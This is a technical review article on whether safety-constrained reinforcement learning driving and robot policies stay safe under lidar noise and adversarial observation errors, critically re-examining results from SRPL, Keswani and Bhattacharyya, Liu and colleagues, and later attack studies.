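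Unlike a filter, SRPL never blocks an action. Nothing forces the policy to use the prediction, so SRPL doesn't guarantee safety, but it also has no threshold that could make the car stop whenever the estimated risk is high. A filter could also check an SRPL policy's actions.

Noise can also make a safety filter fail. If a sensor overstates every distance by 5 metres, a car half a metre from the wall appears to be 5.5 metres away. The filter then allows it to move 55 centimetres, enough to hit the wall. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore includes among its requirements for a safety filter up-to-date state estimates with justified bounds on their uncertainty.

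### Earlier work on predicting lane position

Researchers fed predictions to driving policies before SRPL, and such predictions can concern things other than safety violations. In *Learning predictive representations in autonomous driving to improve deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Graves, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to predict the vehicle's future distance from the lane's centre and angle to the road, using camera images. The driving policy received these predictions, the vehicle's speed and its last action instead of the images.

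Each prediction is a discounted sum of future values:

φ(s) = E[ Σᵢ γⁱ cₜ₊ᵢ₊₁ ]

where c contains the lane position and the road angle. The expectation assumes that the vehicle keeps repeating roughly its last action. Predictions for the policy being trained would be much less useful, because a perfect policy would always stay in the centre. Every predicted deviation would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing about the bend ahead. Asking what would happen if the vehicle carried straight on reveals how much it needs to turn.

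The predictions used five values of γ, from 0 (the next step only) to 0.97 (an effective range of about 33 steps). On many of the test roads in a racing simulator, this combination outperformed a policy that learned from images. It even beat a policy that also received the exact current lane position and angle. Versions with a single value of γ learned well at first but then became unstable.

*Learning robust driving policies without online exploration* (Graves, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of a small wheeled robot that learned to follow lanes marked with tape entirely from recorded data. On a rectangular test road, the robot never left the lane in either direction. A policy trained directly on images with the same data was out of the lane 3.8% of the time anticlockwise and 54.2% clockwise.

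The researchers then damaged the lane markings and added distracting ones, neither of which had appeared in training.

| Test road | Out of lane, intact markings | Out of lane, damaged markings |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 0% | 0% |
| Oval | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| Complex loop | 0% | 9.4% |

Graves and colleagues took this as evidence of robustness. The robot kept driving, but its performance clearly fell on two of the three roads. The 2020 paper labels the same measurements "near out of lane", so they may include moments when the robot was only close to the edge. The image-based policy had already proved too unsafe to test further, so there is no comparison to show whether the predictions reduced the harm from damaged markings. The camera recorded the damaged tape accurately, so this was a test of unfamiliar roads rather than observation noise.

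The lane predictions are relevant to safety, since leaving the lane is dangerous, but they contain nothing about other vehicles and do not measure how close the car is to a violation. For example, a car centred in its lane would have excellent predicted lane positions even if it were about to hit a stopped lorry.

### SRPL in simulated driving

The original SRPL experiments included SafeMetaDrive, a driving task in which every collision incurs a cost and the cost limit is 1. The researchers trained four safe reinforcement learning algorithms with and without the steps-to-cost prediction, using five random seeds for each. Besides CPO and TRPO-PID, these were SauteRL, which adds the remaining cost allowance to the policy's input, and CRPO, which alternates between raising reward and lowering cost.

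| Algorithm | Success rate without SRPL | Success rate with SRPL | Total cost without SRPL | Total cost with SRPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.088 ± 0.10 | 0.47 ± 0.34 | 2,715 ± 366 | 1,997 ± 151 |
| TRPO-PID | 0.076 ± 0.17 | 0.12 ± 0.29 | 2,471 ± 1,326 | 2,001 ± 1,014 |
| SauteRL | 0.08 ± 0.09 | 0.15 ± 0.12 | 10,170 ± 1,196 | 8,682 ± 814 |
| CRPO | 0.22 ± 0.24 | 0.53 ± 0.18 | 2,966 ± 732 | 2,889 ± 549 |

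CPO's success rate rose about fivefold and CRPO's more than doubled, but the spreads are wide. If the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across the five seeds, a t-test gives borderline p-values of about 0.06 for CPO and 0.05 for CRPO. CPO's 26% reduction in cost is more convincing. CRPO's reduction is less than 3% and could easily be chance.

The researchers ran the same four algorithms on three other tasks, one with the simulated hand and two with a simple robot that had to avoid hazards. SRPL improved both average performance and average safety in all 16 combinations of the four algorithms and four tasks, and this consistency is better evidence than any single comparison.

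Even so, the best policy in SafeMetaDrive failed almost half the time. The researchers had trouble training the algorithms without SRPL on this task and stabilised them by making each policy update smaller, which tends to slow learning. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how quickly the policies learned rather than how well they would eventually have driven. CPO's gain did not carry over to recorded Waymo traffic. Keswani and Bhattacharyya found that adding SRPL there lowered its success rate from 88% to 82%, though its mean cost also fell from 2.00 to 1.52.

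### Three designs for the prediction

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* also compares three kinds of safety information that a policy could receive:

- a single number, the expected likelihood of a violation under the current policy
- a distribution over steps to the next violation, learned only from the current policy's drives
- the same kind of distribution, learned from the drives of recent past policies as well, as in SRPL

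The single number did not improve on plain CPO, probably because CPO already trains a cost critic that contains the same information. The distribution from current drives helped, and the SRPL version helped most. The paper attributes SRPL's advantage to wider coverage of situations and a more stable input, since a prediction tied to the current policy shifts whenever the policy changes.

Another possible reason comes from Graves and colleagues' argument against predicting a perfect policy's behaviour. If the current policy rarely crashes, almost every label from its drives falls in the last bin, and the prediction hardly varies. Keeping drives by worse policies preserves some examples of what leads to a crash, but even SRPL eventually discards those drives, so its prediction could become less informative as the policy improves.

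The comparison does not fully separate the effect of the prediction's form from the effect of the data used to produce it. None of the three designs used a single number learned from past policies, so such a number might do nearly as well as a distribution.

### Lidar, depth and colour images

The last relevant experiment tested whether SRPL helps more when the policy's input is harder to interpret. It used a non-driving task in which a simple robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, using lidar readings, depth images or colour (RGB) images. The table gives the raw results for CPO.

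| Input | Return without SRPL | Return with SRPL | Cost per 100 steps without SRPL | Cost per 100 steps with SRPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 6.45 ± 2.91 | 11.63 ± 2.28 | 1.61 ± 0.12 | 1.49 ± 0.03 |
| Depth | 3.78 ± 2.41 | 9.44 ± 3.86 | 1.91 ± 0.48 | 1.66 ± 0.10 |
| RGB | 2.54 ± 1.84 | 8.13 ± 4.46 | 2.00 ± 0.33 | 1.70 ± 0.37 |

Several of the percentage changes reported in the paper do not match these values. It lists cost reductions of about 20%, 27% and 30%, but the raw figures give 7%, 13% and 15%.

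It concludes that safety representations become increasingly important as the input grows more complex. For return, this holds only if the gain is measured as a percentage of the starting score. SRPL added 5.2 points with lidar, 5.7 with depth images and 5.6 with colour images, so the absolute gain was nearly constant while the starting score fell. The reduction in cost grew from 0.12 to 0.30 per 100 steps, but with colour images the spread between runs was larger than the reduction.

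This experiment varied the type of input, not the amount of noise. A colour image is harder for a network to interpret than a list of distances, but it can still show the scene accurately. A policy that handles complicated inputs better is therefore not necessarily more robust to inaccurate ones.

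## Does predicting danger make a policy steadier under noise?

The main test of SRPL under noise comes from Keswani and Bhattacharyya's December 2025 preprint. They trained driving policies with and without the steps-to-cost prediction, then added random errors to the lidar readings. The mean cost of a policy trained with CPO rose from about 2 to over 10 without the prediction, but stayed below 3 with it. The experiment doesn't establish what caused this large difference.

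### Driving with clean readings

The study used five safe reinforcement learning algorithms:

- CPO keeps each policy update small and tries to satisfy the cost constraint at every update.
- PPO-Lagrangian subtracts cost from reward, using a weight that grows while cost is above the threshold.
- TRPO-PID adjusts the weight on cost with a feedback controller.
- OnCRPO switches between raising reward and lowering cost, depending on whether the policy currently meets the constraint.
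- P3O adds a penalty to its objective when cost exceeds the threshold.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained each algorithm with and without SRPL on 5,000 Waymo scenes, and separately on 5,000 nuPlan scenes from Boston. They tested each policy on 1,000 held-out scenes from the dataset it was trained on. Each cell in the table gives the result without SRPL, then with it.

| Algorithm | Waymo success rate | Waymo cost | Boston success rate | Boston cost |
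|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.88 → 0.82 | 2.00 → 1.52 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.81 → 0.90 | 2.03 → 1.54 | 0.72 → 0.66 | 1.57 → 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 0.67 → 0.92 | 1.15 → 1.22 | 0.52 → 0.71 | 2.49 → 5.17 |
| OnCRPO | 0.82 → 0.83 | 2.61 → 1.60 | 0.92 → 0.74 | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| P3O | 0.89 → 0.93 | 1.96 → 1.25 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 3.24 → 2.75 |

On the Waymo scenes, SRPL mostly helped. TRPO-PID changed the most, with 59% higher reward and 6% higher cost. Only CPO reached its destination less often with SRPL.

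The Boston results are less favourable to SRPL. OnCRPO without SRPL had the highest success rate of the ten policies, but adding SRPL reduced it from 0.92 to 0.74 and more than doubled the cost. SRPL raised TRPO-PID's success rate but also doubled its cost. Only P3O improved on both measures in both datasets when SRPL was added.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya also tested each policy on the dataset it had not trained on.

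| Algorithm | Boston to Waymo, success rate | Boston to Waymo, cost | Waymo to Boston, success rate | Waymo to Boston, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.76 → 0.72 | 2.12 → 2.63 | 0.79 → 0.83 | 2.13 → 0.86 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.75 → 0.60 | 3.49 → 1.45 | 0.65 → 0.49 | 2.85 → 1.61 |
| TRPO-PID | 0.42 → 0.69 | 2.95 → 5.43 | 0.56 → 0.65 | 9.70 → 3.25 |
| OnCRPO | 0.90 → 0.71 | 7.61 → 3.81 | 0.75 → 0.77 | 2.50 → 4.56 |
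| P3O | 0.74 → 0.92 | 2.22 → 2.68 | 0.75 → 0.56 | 3.23 → 1.79 |

Keswani and Bhattacharyya correctly conclude that SRPL improves generalisation in several cases, but the success rate rose in five of the ten comparisons and fell in the other five, while cost fell in six and rose in four. The most striking success is CPO with SRPL (SRPL-CPO), which drove better in Boston after training on Waymo scenes than after training in Boston. They attribute results like this to the greater variety of the Waymo traffic.

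Across both tables, SRPL improved both success and cost in six of 20 comparisons and worsened both in two. In the other 12, one improved and the other worsened. So with clean readings, SRPL changes the balance between progress and safety more often than it improves both.

### Effect sizes and significance

The abstract reports effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.86 for these improvements, which would be large by the usual conventions, but they appear to be overstated.

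Keswani and Bhattacharyya compared the policies with and without SRPL scene by scene, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones dominate. Their formula for the effect size is

r = |z| / √n

where z is the test statistic and n is the sample size, which they give as 1,000 pairs. The following check is arithmetic on their published figures.

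Success is a yes-or-no outcome, so in each scene SRPL either turns a failure into a success, turns a success into a failure, or changes nothing. If the first happens in b scenes and the second in c scenes, the statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

PPO-Lagrangian's success rate on the 1,000 Waymo scenes rose from 0.81 to 0.90, so b − c is 90. The statistic is largest when c is zero, which gives z = √90, or about 9.5. Dividing by √1,000 gives an effect size of at most about 0.30, but Keswani and Bhattacharyya report 0.85.

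The reported effect sizes may be based only on the scenes where the two outcomes differed. If 98 scenes improved and 8 got worse, dividing z by √106 gives the reported 0.85, while dividing by √1,000 gives 0.28, a small effect on the paper's own scale. For TRPO-PID, whose success rate rose by 25 percentage points, dividing by √1,000 gives at most 0.50, compared with a reported 0.86.

The improvements can still be statistically significant, because significance depends on z, not r. But of the 40 tests in the two sets of results, 29 are marked significant, and SRPL made the policy worse in 10 of those 29.

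Another problem is that the tests may compare only two individual policies. Keswani and Bhattacharyya used four random seeds but do not explain how they combined them. For CPO's success rate of 0.88, they report a standard deviation of 0.33, which is what 1,000 single yes-or-no outcomes would give. Averaging the outcomes of four policies in each scene would normally produce a smaller spread. If each test compared only two policies, a significant result shows that those two drive differently, but retraining the same algorithm with a new seed might also produce a significant difference.

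At least one published figure is also impossible, probably because of a typing error. The reported standard deviation for the share of Boston scenes in which SRPL-CPO left the road is 0.68, but a yes-or-no outcome cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.5.

### Costs and actions under lidar noise

Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested the policies trained on Waymo scenes by adding Gaussian noise to their lidar readings, using 500 held-out Waymo scenes at each noise level. Assuming linear scaling, a σ of 0.01 means a typical error of half a metre, and 0.1 means 5 metres.

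CPO's cost rose above 10 even at relatively low noise levels, while SRPL-CPO's stayed below 3 at every level tested. Each violation adds 2 to the cost, so a mean cost of 10 is equivalent to five violations per scene. Keswani and Bhattacharyya report a similar pattern for the other algorithms, where costs stayed between 0 and 3 for the SRPL versions and rose for the others. They also report that the SRPL versions earned more reward at low to moderate noise. In the text, they give separate cost figures only for CPO.

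Neither the text nor the captions mention error bars or significance tests for the noise results. The choice of scenes is unlikely to explain the gap for CPO. Its cost had a standard deviation of 6.38 on clean data, so the mean over 500 scenes has a standard error of about 0.3. Even if noise increased the standard deviation fivefold, a rise of 8 would be more than five standard errors. Chance variation in training is harder to rule out, for the same reason as in the clean tests, and one unusually fragile CPO policy could produce the whole gap.

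To find out why SRPL helped, Keswani and Bhattacharyya compared the actions of CPO and SRPL-CPO on 100 observations at each of two noise levels. They report that SRPL reduced the variance of the actions by 3.5 percentage points at σ = 0.01 and by 79.7 percentage points at σ = 0.1, but they do not say what these are percentages of. They may have measured the percentage by which noise increased each policy's variance, then subtracted one increase from the other.

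The 3.5-point figure is a problem for the idea that steadier actions explain the lower cost. At σ = 0.01, CPO and SRPL-CPO were almost equally steady. If CPO's cost was already much higher at a noise level near 0.01, something other than steadiness must account for most of that gap. Publishing the cost and variance at the same noise levels would show whether they change together.

### The argument for a stabilising effect

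Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that the prediction acts as a stabilising signal, which makes the policy less sensitive to errors in its readings. For this to explain the results, and for the results to matter on a real road, five claims need to be true:

1. Noise changes the danger prediction less than it changes the raw readings.
2. The policy relies on the prediction enough for this to matter.
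3. Steadier actions are safer.
4. The lower cost does not come simply from more cautious driving.
5. Gaussian noise is a fair substitute for real sensor faults.

The argument also depends on which readings the steps-to-cost model received during the noise test. If it received the same noisy readings as the policy, its prediction contained no additional information about the road. In the notation of information theory, with s for the true state, o for the noisy observation and S(o) for the prediction,

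I(s; o, S(o)) = I(s; o)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Anything a policy could do with the readings and the prediction, an ideal policy could do with the readings alone, by calculating the prediction itself. Any gain must therefore come from how the trained policy uses its input. There is plenty of room for such a gain, because trained policies are far from ideal. Even on clean data, CPO's mean cost was more than 12 times that of the replayed human drives.

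If the model instead received clean readings, the prediction would reveal dangers that the noise had hidden from the policy. This could keep cost low, but a real car would not benefit because it has no clean copy of its sensor data.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya do not say whether they added noise before or after calculating the prediction. Their algorithm calculates it from the same observation the policy receives, which suggests that both were noisy, but adding noise afterwards would also fit their description. The code might settle the question, but as of January 2026 the preprint's listing had no link to any. Repeating the test both ways would require no new training.

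### Does noise change the prediction less than the readings?

Keswani and Bhattacharyya do not report how much noise changed the prediction. Some limits follow from its form, however.

With 120 beams, independent noise moves the lidar vector by a typical distance of √120 × σ, which is 0.11 at σ = 0.01 and 1.1 at σ = 0.1. The prediction consists of 30 probabilities that add up to 1, so it cannot move by more than √2 (about 1.41). Once σ is above about 0.13, the lidar vector typically moves further than the prediction can.

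The claim could be false at low noise. Shifting a tenth of the probability from one bin to another changes the prediction by 0.14, more than the readings change at σ = 0.01. A network that reacts sharply to small changes in distance could easily produce such a shift.

The fixed range of the prediction might still help the policy. A beam that meets no obstacle reads 1.0, and noise can push it to 1.1, a value that never occurred in training. Keswani and Bhattacharyya do not say whether they capped such readings at 1.0. If they did not, the policy without SRPL had to act on input entirely outside its training data, whereas 30 of the numbers that the SRPL policy received still looked like an ordinary prediction.

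However, a prediction can look ordinary and still be wrong. At σ = 0.1, random noise on an open road creates a phantom obstacle about 13 metres closer than the real limit of the sensor's range. If the steps-to-cost model relies mainly on the nearest obstacle, this error brings the predicted collision forward by about nine steps, or four to five bins, for a car travelling 1.5 metres per step. A model that combined readings from many beams would be less affected, but training on clean readings doesn't particularly encourage this.

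Running the model on clean and noisy versions of the same observations would directly measure how much the noise changes its prediction. Comparing both predictions with the actual number of steps before a violation would also show whether the noisy prediction was still accurate.

### Does the policy rely on the prediction?

SRPL adds the prediction to the policy's input but does not remove the noisy readings. In the earlier example, the steering angle is a weighted sum of 120 readings, each with a weight of size w, and independent noise shifts the angle by about 11wσ. Adding a perfectly steady prediction to the sum does not reduce that shift. The policy becomes steadier only if training also makes w smaller, so that steering depends more on the prediction and less on the readings.

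Some evidence suggests that policies learn to use the prediction. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* trained a steps-to-cost model while a simple robot learned to press buttons in the right order, then froze the model and gave its predictions to a new CPO policy learning a different task, reaching a goal while avoiding hazards. The new policy learned faster than plain CPO and satisfied its constraint sooner, which would be surprising if it had ignored the predictions. Keswani and Bhattacharyya similarly found that their SRPL policies improved faster early in training.

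This is evidence about learning with clean observations. A prediction could help a policy early in training, then lose its influence as the policy learns to interpret the readings without it. The driving experiment does not show how much the trained policies depended on the prediction.

To test whether the prediction itself protects SRPL-CPO, one could replace it during the noise test with a prediction from a randomly chosen other scene. If the policy's cost still stayed below 3, the protection would have to come from something that happened in training rather than from the prediction at that moment.

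A second control would test whether the prediction has to be about danger. SRPL adds a network and 30 inputs, and either might change how a policy learns. Graves and colleagues improved a driving policy with predictions of lane position rather than collisions. Comparing SRPL with a policy trained with 30 such predictions, from a network of the same size, would show whether predicting violations gives any extra protection against noise.

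### Are steadier actions safer?

The variance of a policy's actions over 100 different observations partly reflects real differences between the scenes. If half the scenes require full braking (−1) and half require full acceleration (+1), a perfect policy has a variance of 1, while a policy that coasts in every scene has a variance of 0. The coasting policy is steadier by this measure, but it will crash in the scenes that require braking.

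A better measure compares the action for each clean observation with the action for a noisy copy of the same observation:

change = average of ‖μ(o + noise) − μ(o)‖²

where μ is the policy's mean action. This equals zero for the perfect policy in the example if noise does not affect it, however much its actions vary between scenes. Keswani and Bhattacharyya plotted clean and noisy actions together, so they had the data for this calculation, but the figures they report are variances.

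The coasting policy would also score zero on this better measure, so a useful test would separate scenes with a real obstacle ahead from scenes with a clear road. Under noise, a safe policy should still brake for the obstacle and should not brake on the clear road. The mean action over all 100 observations could hide a failure in a few dangerous ones.

The study also measured steadiness for only one pair of policies, CPO and SRPL-CPO, so any other difference between them might explain the lower cost. It tested ten policies trained on Waymo scenes at several noise levels, and plotting action change against cost for all ten would show whether steadier policies generally have fewer violations.

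### Caution as a rival explanation

One such difference is that SRPL-CPO drives more cautiously, or at least makes less progress. With clean readings on the Waymo scenes, adding SRPL to CPO lowered the success rate, mean reward (from 76.30 to 67.79), and route completion (from 0.74 to 0.60). Keswani and Bhattacharyya describe the combination as conservative.

Slower driving could make a policy look robust. In the earlier braking example, a car at 15 m/s needed 18.75 metres to stop and crashed because it braked 5 metres late. At 12 m/s, it would need only 12 metres, so it could brake at the same point and stop with almost 2 metres to spare. Slowing down would lower the policy's cost under noise without making its readings more accurate or its actions steadier.

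The SRPL versions may still be driving more slowly, even though they get higher reward at low to moderate noise, because a slow car that arrives can get more reward than a fast car that crashes on the way. Keswani and Bhattacharyya acknowledge that performance declines at higher noise levels, where a policy that barely moves would also keep its cost below 3.

However, the evidence that SRPL-CPO drives more cautiously is mixed. It left the drivable area in 21% of the clean Waymo scenes, compared with 16% for CPO, and a policy that was only more cautious should have left it less often. SRPL-CPO's lower total cost must therefore come from fewer collisions or from violations that ended sooner.

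The fall in route completion is also weak evidence. Route completion is the distance driven divided by the length of the recorded track, so it should usually lie between 0 and 1, but its standard deviation for SRPL-CPO is 3.07, which means a few scenes have extreme values. If the errors in the two averages are independent, the difference of 0.14 has a standard error of about 0.11. The falls in reward and success are more convincing.

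Other algorithms would be a fairer test than CPO. On the same clean scenes, SRPL raised P3O's reward from 83.76 to 88.72 and its success rate from 0.89 to 0.93, while lowering its cost and off-road rate. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-PID also earned more reward with SRPL. If SRPL protects these policies from noise as well as it protects CPO, caution is unlikely to be the main reason. Keswani and Bhattacharyya's general description of the noise results suggests that it may, but the only comparison they describe with numbers is for CPO, where caution is the most plausible explanation.

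*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, the original SRPL paper, reports training CPO with several cost limits, with and without SRPL, on a simulated hand and a four-legged robot. Plots of final return against total cost during training showed that SRPL-CPO was safer at a given level of performance, but these tests did not add noise. As a similar control for driving, researchers could train plain CPO with stricter cost limits until its clean reward fell to about 68, then compare it with SRPL-CPO under the same noise. Publishing each policy's average speed would be an easier first check.

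### Gaussian noise and real faults

Keswani and Bhattacharyya introduce their noise test with rain, fog, lens flare and the sudden change of light at the end of a tunnel. None of these closely resembles independent Gaussian error on each lidar beam, and the last two mainly affect cameras, which their policies do not use. Accordingly, they recommend SRPL for robustness to Gaussian noise specifically and call for tests with more realistic corruptions. They also list as limitations the fixed number of scenes and the dependence of SRPL's effect on the algorithm and dataset.

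Lidar tests in other fields have similar weaknesses. In *A Sensor-Aware Phenomenological Framework for Lidar Degradation Simulation and SLAM Robustness Evaluation*, Felix, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied software that uses lidar to build a map and locate a vehicle on it. They list blocked views and a reduced field of view as problems alongside noise, and argue that existing robustness tests either lack a physical basis or miss the behaviour of particular sensors. Their method applies simulated faults to real point clouds.

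The noise in the driving test was also limited to the lidar readings, as far as Keswani and Bhattacharyya describe it. The vehicle's speed, heading and waypoints apparently stayed exact. A policy that depends more on its waypoints and less on its lidar would look robust in this test, even though a fault in its positioning system could send it off the road.

Missing returns are probably the most important omission, because they can make a steady prediction dangerous. If fog hides a pedestrian so completely that the readings match those of an empty road, the steps-to-cost model keeps predicting no violation until the pedestrian reappears, and the policy's actions stay steady too. Deleting the returns from selected obstacles and recording whether the car still slows down would reveal this failure, but adding more Gaussian noise would not.

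## Why a policy trained under safety constraints can still be fragile

The CPO policy whose cost rose from about 2 to over 10 under lidar noise had been trained under a safety constraint. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that such fragility should be expected, because the best policy under a constraint usually leaves no margin before violating it.

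### Tempting problems

The argument concerns problems in which a policy can earn more reward by violating the safety constraint. A policy is feasible if its expected cost is at most the threshold κ, and the optimal policy is the feasible one with the highest expected reward. A policy is tempting if its expected reward is higher than the optimal policy's, and a problem is tempting if it has at least one such policy. Every tempting policy violates the constraint, because no feasible policy earns more than the optimal one.

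If a problem has no tempting policy, the constraint changes nothing, and ordinary reinforcement learning would find a safe policy just by maximising reward. Raising κ far enough removes all tempting policies from any problem.

Whether a driving task is tempting depends on its reward. Keswani and Bhattacharyya mainly reward the distance the car advances, so without discounting, a completed route earns about the same total at any speed. But with a discount factor of 0.99, a car that covers 100 metres at 1 metre per step earns a distance reward of 63, and one that covers it at 2 metres per step earns 79. If the faster car also has more collisions than κ allows, the task is probably tempting.

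### Why the best safe policy spends its whole cost allowance

Suppose the limit κ on expected cost is 1. A cautious policy has an expected reward of 70 and an expected cost of 0.5, while a reckless one has an expected reward of 100 and an expected cost of 3. Before each drive, the software picks the reckless policy with probability 0.2 and the cautious one otherwise. This mixture has an expected cost of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1, which satisfies the constraint. Its expected reward is 76, which is higher than the cautious policy's 70, so the cautious policy isn't optimal.

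The same trick works on any policy that costs less than κ, as long as a tempting policy exists. The probability of choosing the tempting policy is

α = (κ − C_safe) / (C_tempting − C_safe)

where C_safe and C_tempting are the two expected costs. Liu and colleagues conclude that the optimal policy of a tempting problem has an expected cost of exactly κ. Any observation error that raises its expected cost, however slightly, then breaks the constraint.

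This result needs an enlarged class of policies, because the mixture must store which policy was picked at the start and follow it for the whole drive. A network that takes only the current observation as input cannot do this. Liu and colleagues suggest that the enlargement is usually unnecessary, since in most environments the achievable combinations of reward and cost form a connected set. However, a connected set guarantees only that some policy has a cost of exactly κ, and that policy could earn less reward than a cautious one.

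The result also holds only for expected cost, so one drive in five in the example is still reckless.

The argument establishes that the optimal policy's expected cost is exactly κ, which leaves no room for any increase, but not how steeply that cost rises under error. If κ is 1.00, an error that raises expected cost to 1.01 breaks the constraint but hardly makes the car more dangerous.

### Errors that raise reward

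A policy that acts on faulty observations behaves like a different policy acting on correct ones. If the errors increase the reward of an optimal safe policy, this different policy earns more than any safe policy can, so it must violate the constraint. A policy that earns more than the best safe one is called a tempting policy.

Liu and colleagues point out that measures of progress, such as speed and distance to the goal, are easy to monitor, whereas a safety violation may give no signal until the collision. For example, a car that underestimates its own speed drives faster than it should and arrives early. An operator who monitors journey times might investigate a vehicle that arrives late but is less likely to set an alarm for one that arrives early.

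Errors that reduce reward can be harmless by comparison. When Liu and colleagues chose errors to minimise the reward of ordinary safe policies in four simulated tasks, the mean cost never rose above its level without errors. These errors made the robots slow, so testing only for lost reward would have missed the errors that made them dangerous.

### How much the cost can rise

Liu and colleagues also derived upper limits on the increase in cost. Let L be the policy sensitivity, defined so that a change of size d in the observation changes the policy's action distribution by at most Ld in total variation. If an adversary with perturbation size ε alters the observation in a single state s and all later observations are correct, the expected cost from that state rises by at most

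2Lε · [ p C + γC / (1 − γ) ]

C is the highest possible cost of one step, and p is the probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step under the worst possible action. The error can change the action by at most Lε. Inside the brackets, pC accounts for the cost of the next step, and γC/(1 − γ) is the highest possible discounted cost of all later steps.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01, C = 2, p = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.02 × (0.2 + 198), or about 3.96. Liu and colleagues infer from the p term that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. The advice is sensible, but the formula gives it little support, because reducing p to zero would lower the limit by only 0.004.

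When the adversary alters every observation in the episode, a policy that satisfied the constraint without errors has an expected cost of at most

κ + 2LεC · [ 1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)² ] · [ p_max + γ/(1 − γ) ]

where p_max is the largest p in any state. The 1/(1 − γ) term adds up the one-step effects over the episode. The term after it accounts for the unfamiliar states that earlier errors lead to, and it grows in proportion to Lε.

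With the same numbers as before, the permitted excess over κ is 0.04 × 496 × 99.1, or about 1,966. But the cost of a step never exceeds 2, so the total discounted cost cannot exceed 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200. The bound is therefore uninformative, because it allows nearly ten times the maximum possible cost, even though the policy's action distribution changes by at most 1% at any step.

Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because the excess vanishes when L or ε is zero, but that is little evidence of its accuracy at other values. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) derives a similar bound for teams of agents, with a 2 in place of the 4. For one agent and the same numbers, this bound still permits an excess of about 1,181.

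A simpler argument gives a tighter bound. If the action distribution changes by at most 1% per step, one can pair each drive with errors to a drive without them so that the two have at most a 1% chance of diverging at each step. Their costs are identical until they diverge, and after that they differ by at most the entire remaining cost. This limits the excess cost to 200 × 0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 100, which is a meaningful bound but too weak to justify certifying a car.

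### Tests on simulated robots in 2022

Liu and colleagues tested their argument on three simple simulated robots: a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant". In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward by moving quickly between two boundaries and incurs a cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward by following a circle that lies partly outside the permitted region. Liu and colleagues trained the policies using PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of 5. The table gives the mean cost per episode across five training seeds, with 50 episodes per policy.

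| Task | Perturbation size | No errors | Random noise | Errors chosen to raise cost | Errors chosen to raise reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.05 | 0.16 | 16.66 | 184.04 | 184.08 |
| Drone-Run | 0.025 | 0.00 | 20.53 | 79.00 | 78.82 |
| Ant-Run | 0.025 | 1.30 | 2.24 | 65.56 | 120.68 |
| Car-Circle | 0.05 | 1.32 | 29.56 | 38.56 | 89.23 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.025 | 4.55 | 14.26 | 24.14 | 20.01 |
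| Ant-Circle | 0.025 | 4.47 | 4.86 | 67.43 | 80.59 |

Every policy met the safety limit without observation errors but far exceeded it under deliberately chosen ones. In four of the six tasks, errors chosen to raise reward did at least as much harm as errors chosen to raise cost, and in Drone-Run they did almost as much.

The harmful errors did not always stay hidden, however. The robots' reward rose in four tasks, but it fell by a third in Car-Circle, from 447 to 296, and from 707 to 122 in Drone-Circle. The search for harmful errors relies on a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong.

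Liu and colleagues also tried errors chosen to change the policy's action as much as possible. These produced a mean cost of 0.04 in Car-Run, compared with 16.66 for random noise, and 4.91 in Car-Circle, compared with 29.56. Large changes in action often made the robots worse at their tasks, which kept them away from danger. This weakens any argument that steadier actions make driving safer, including the one for SRPL, because the error that changes the action most can be quite different from the most dangerous one.

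Adversarial training, in which the policy learns from observations that contain chosen errors, removed most of the excess cost. The next table shows results for the policy trained on errors chosen to raise reward. "Highest cost" is the larger of the mean costs under the two kinds of chosen error in the first table.

| Task | Clean reward, original | Clean reward, adversarial training | Highest cost, original | Highest cost, adversarial training |
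|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 498 | 184.1 | 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 226 | 79.0 | 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 596 | 120.7 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 275 | 89.2 | 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 358 | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 123 | 80.6 | 5.7 |

Three of the six policies still slightly exceeded the limit of 5, and the method reduced clean reward by 11% to 49%. Liu and colleagues warn that it takes a lot of computation and might be unstable on complex problems. Later work has applied adversarial training to driving itself.

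These are results from 2022 on small networks with no traffic, so the figures do not carry over to current driving policies.

### Attacks on safe controllers in 2026

More recent tests have found the same weakness. Fan and colleagues attacked four of the policies Liu and colleagues released, as well as the MetaDrive policy described earlier. At the largest perturbation sizes in their main results, the mean cost per episode rose from 1.14 to 124.80 on CarCircle, from 0.10 to 256.62 on CarRun, from 0.00 to 256.14 on DroneRun and from 0.16 to 54.82 on DroneCircle. Episodes lasted up to 300 steps, so the CarRun and DroneRun policies violated their safety constraints on most steps.

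The damage depended strongly on perturbation size. On CarRun, the cost was 1.88 at a size of 0.05 and over 250 at 0.20. On MetaDrive, changes of just 0.003 to each number in the observation raised the cost to 7.73.

On DroneRun, larger perturbations raised both the cost and the reward, which rose from 829 to 964. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that reward can hide a loss of safety. But the same policy earned 1,137 with clean observations, so even 964 was a 15% drop that an operator who knew its normal performance would have noticed.

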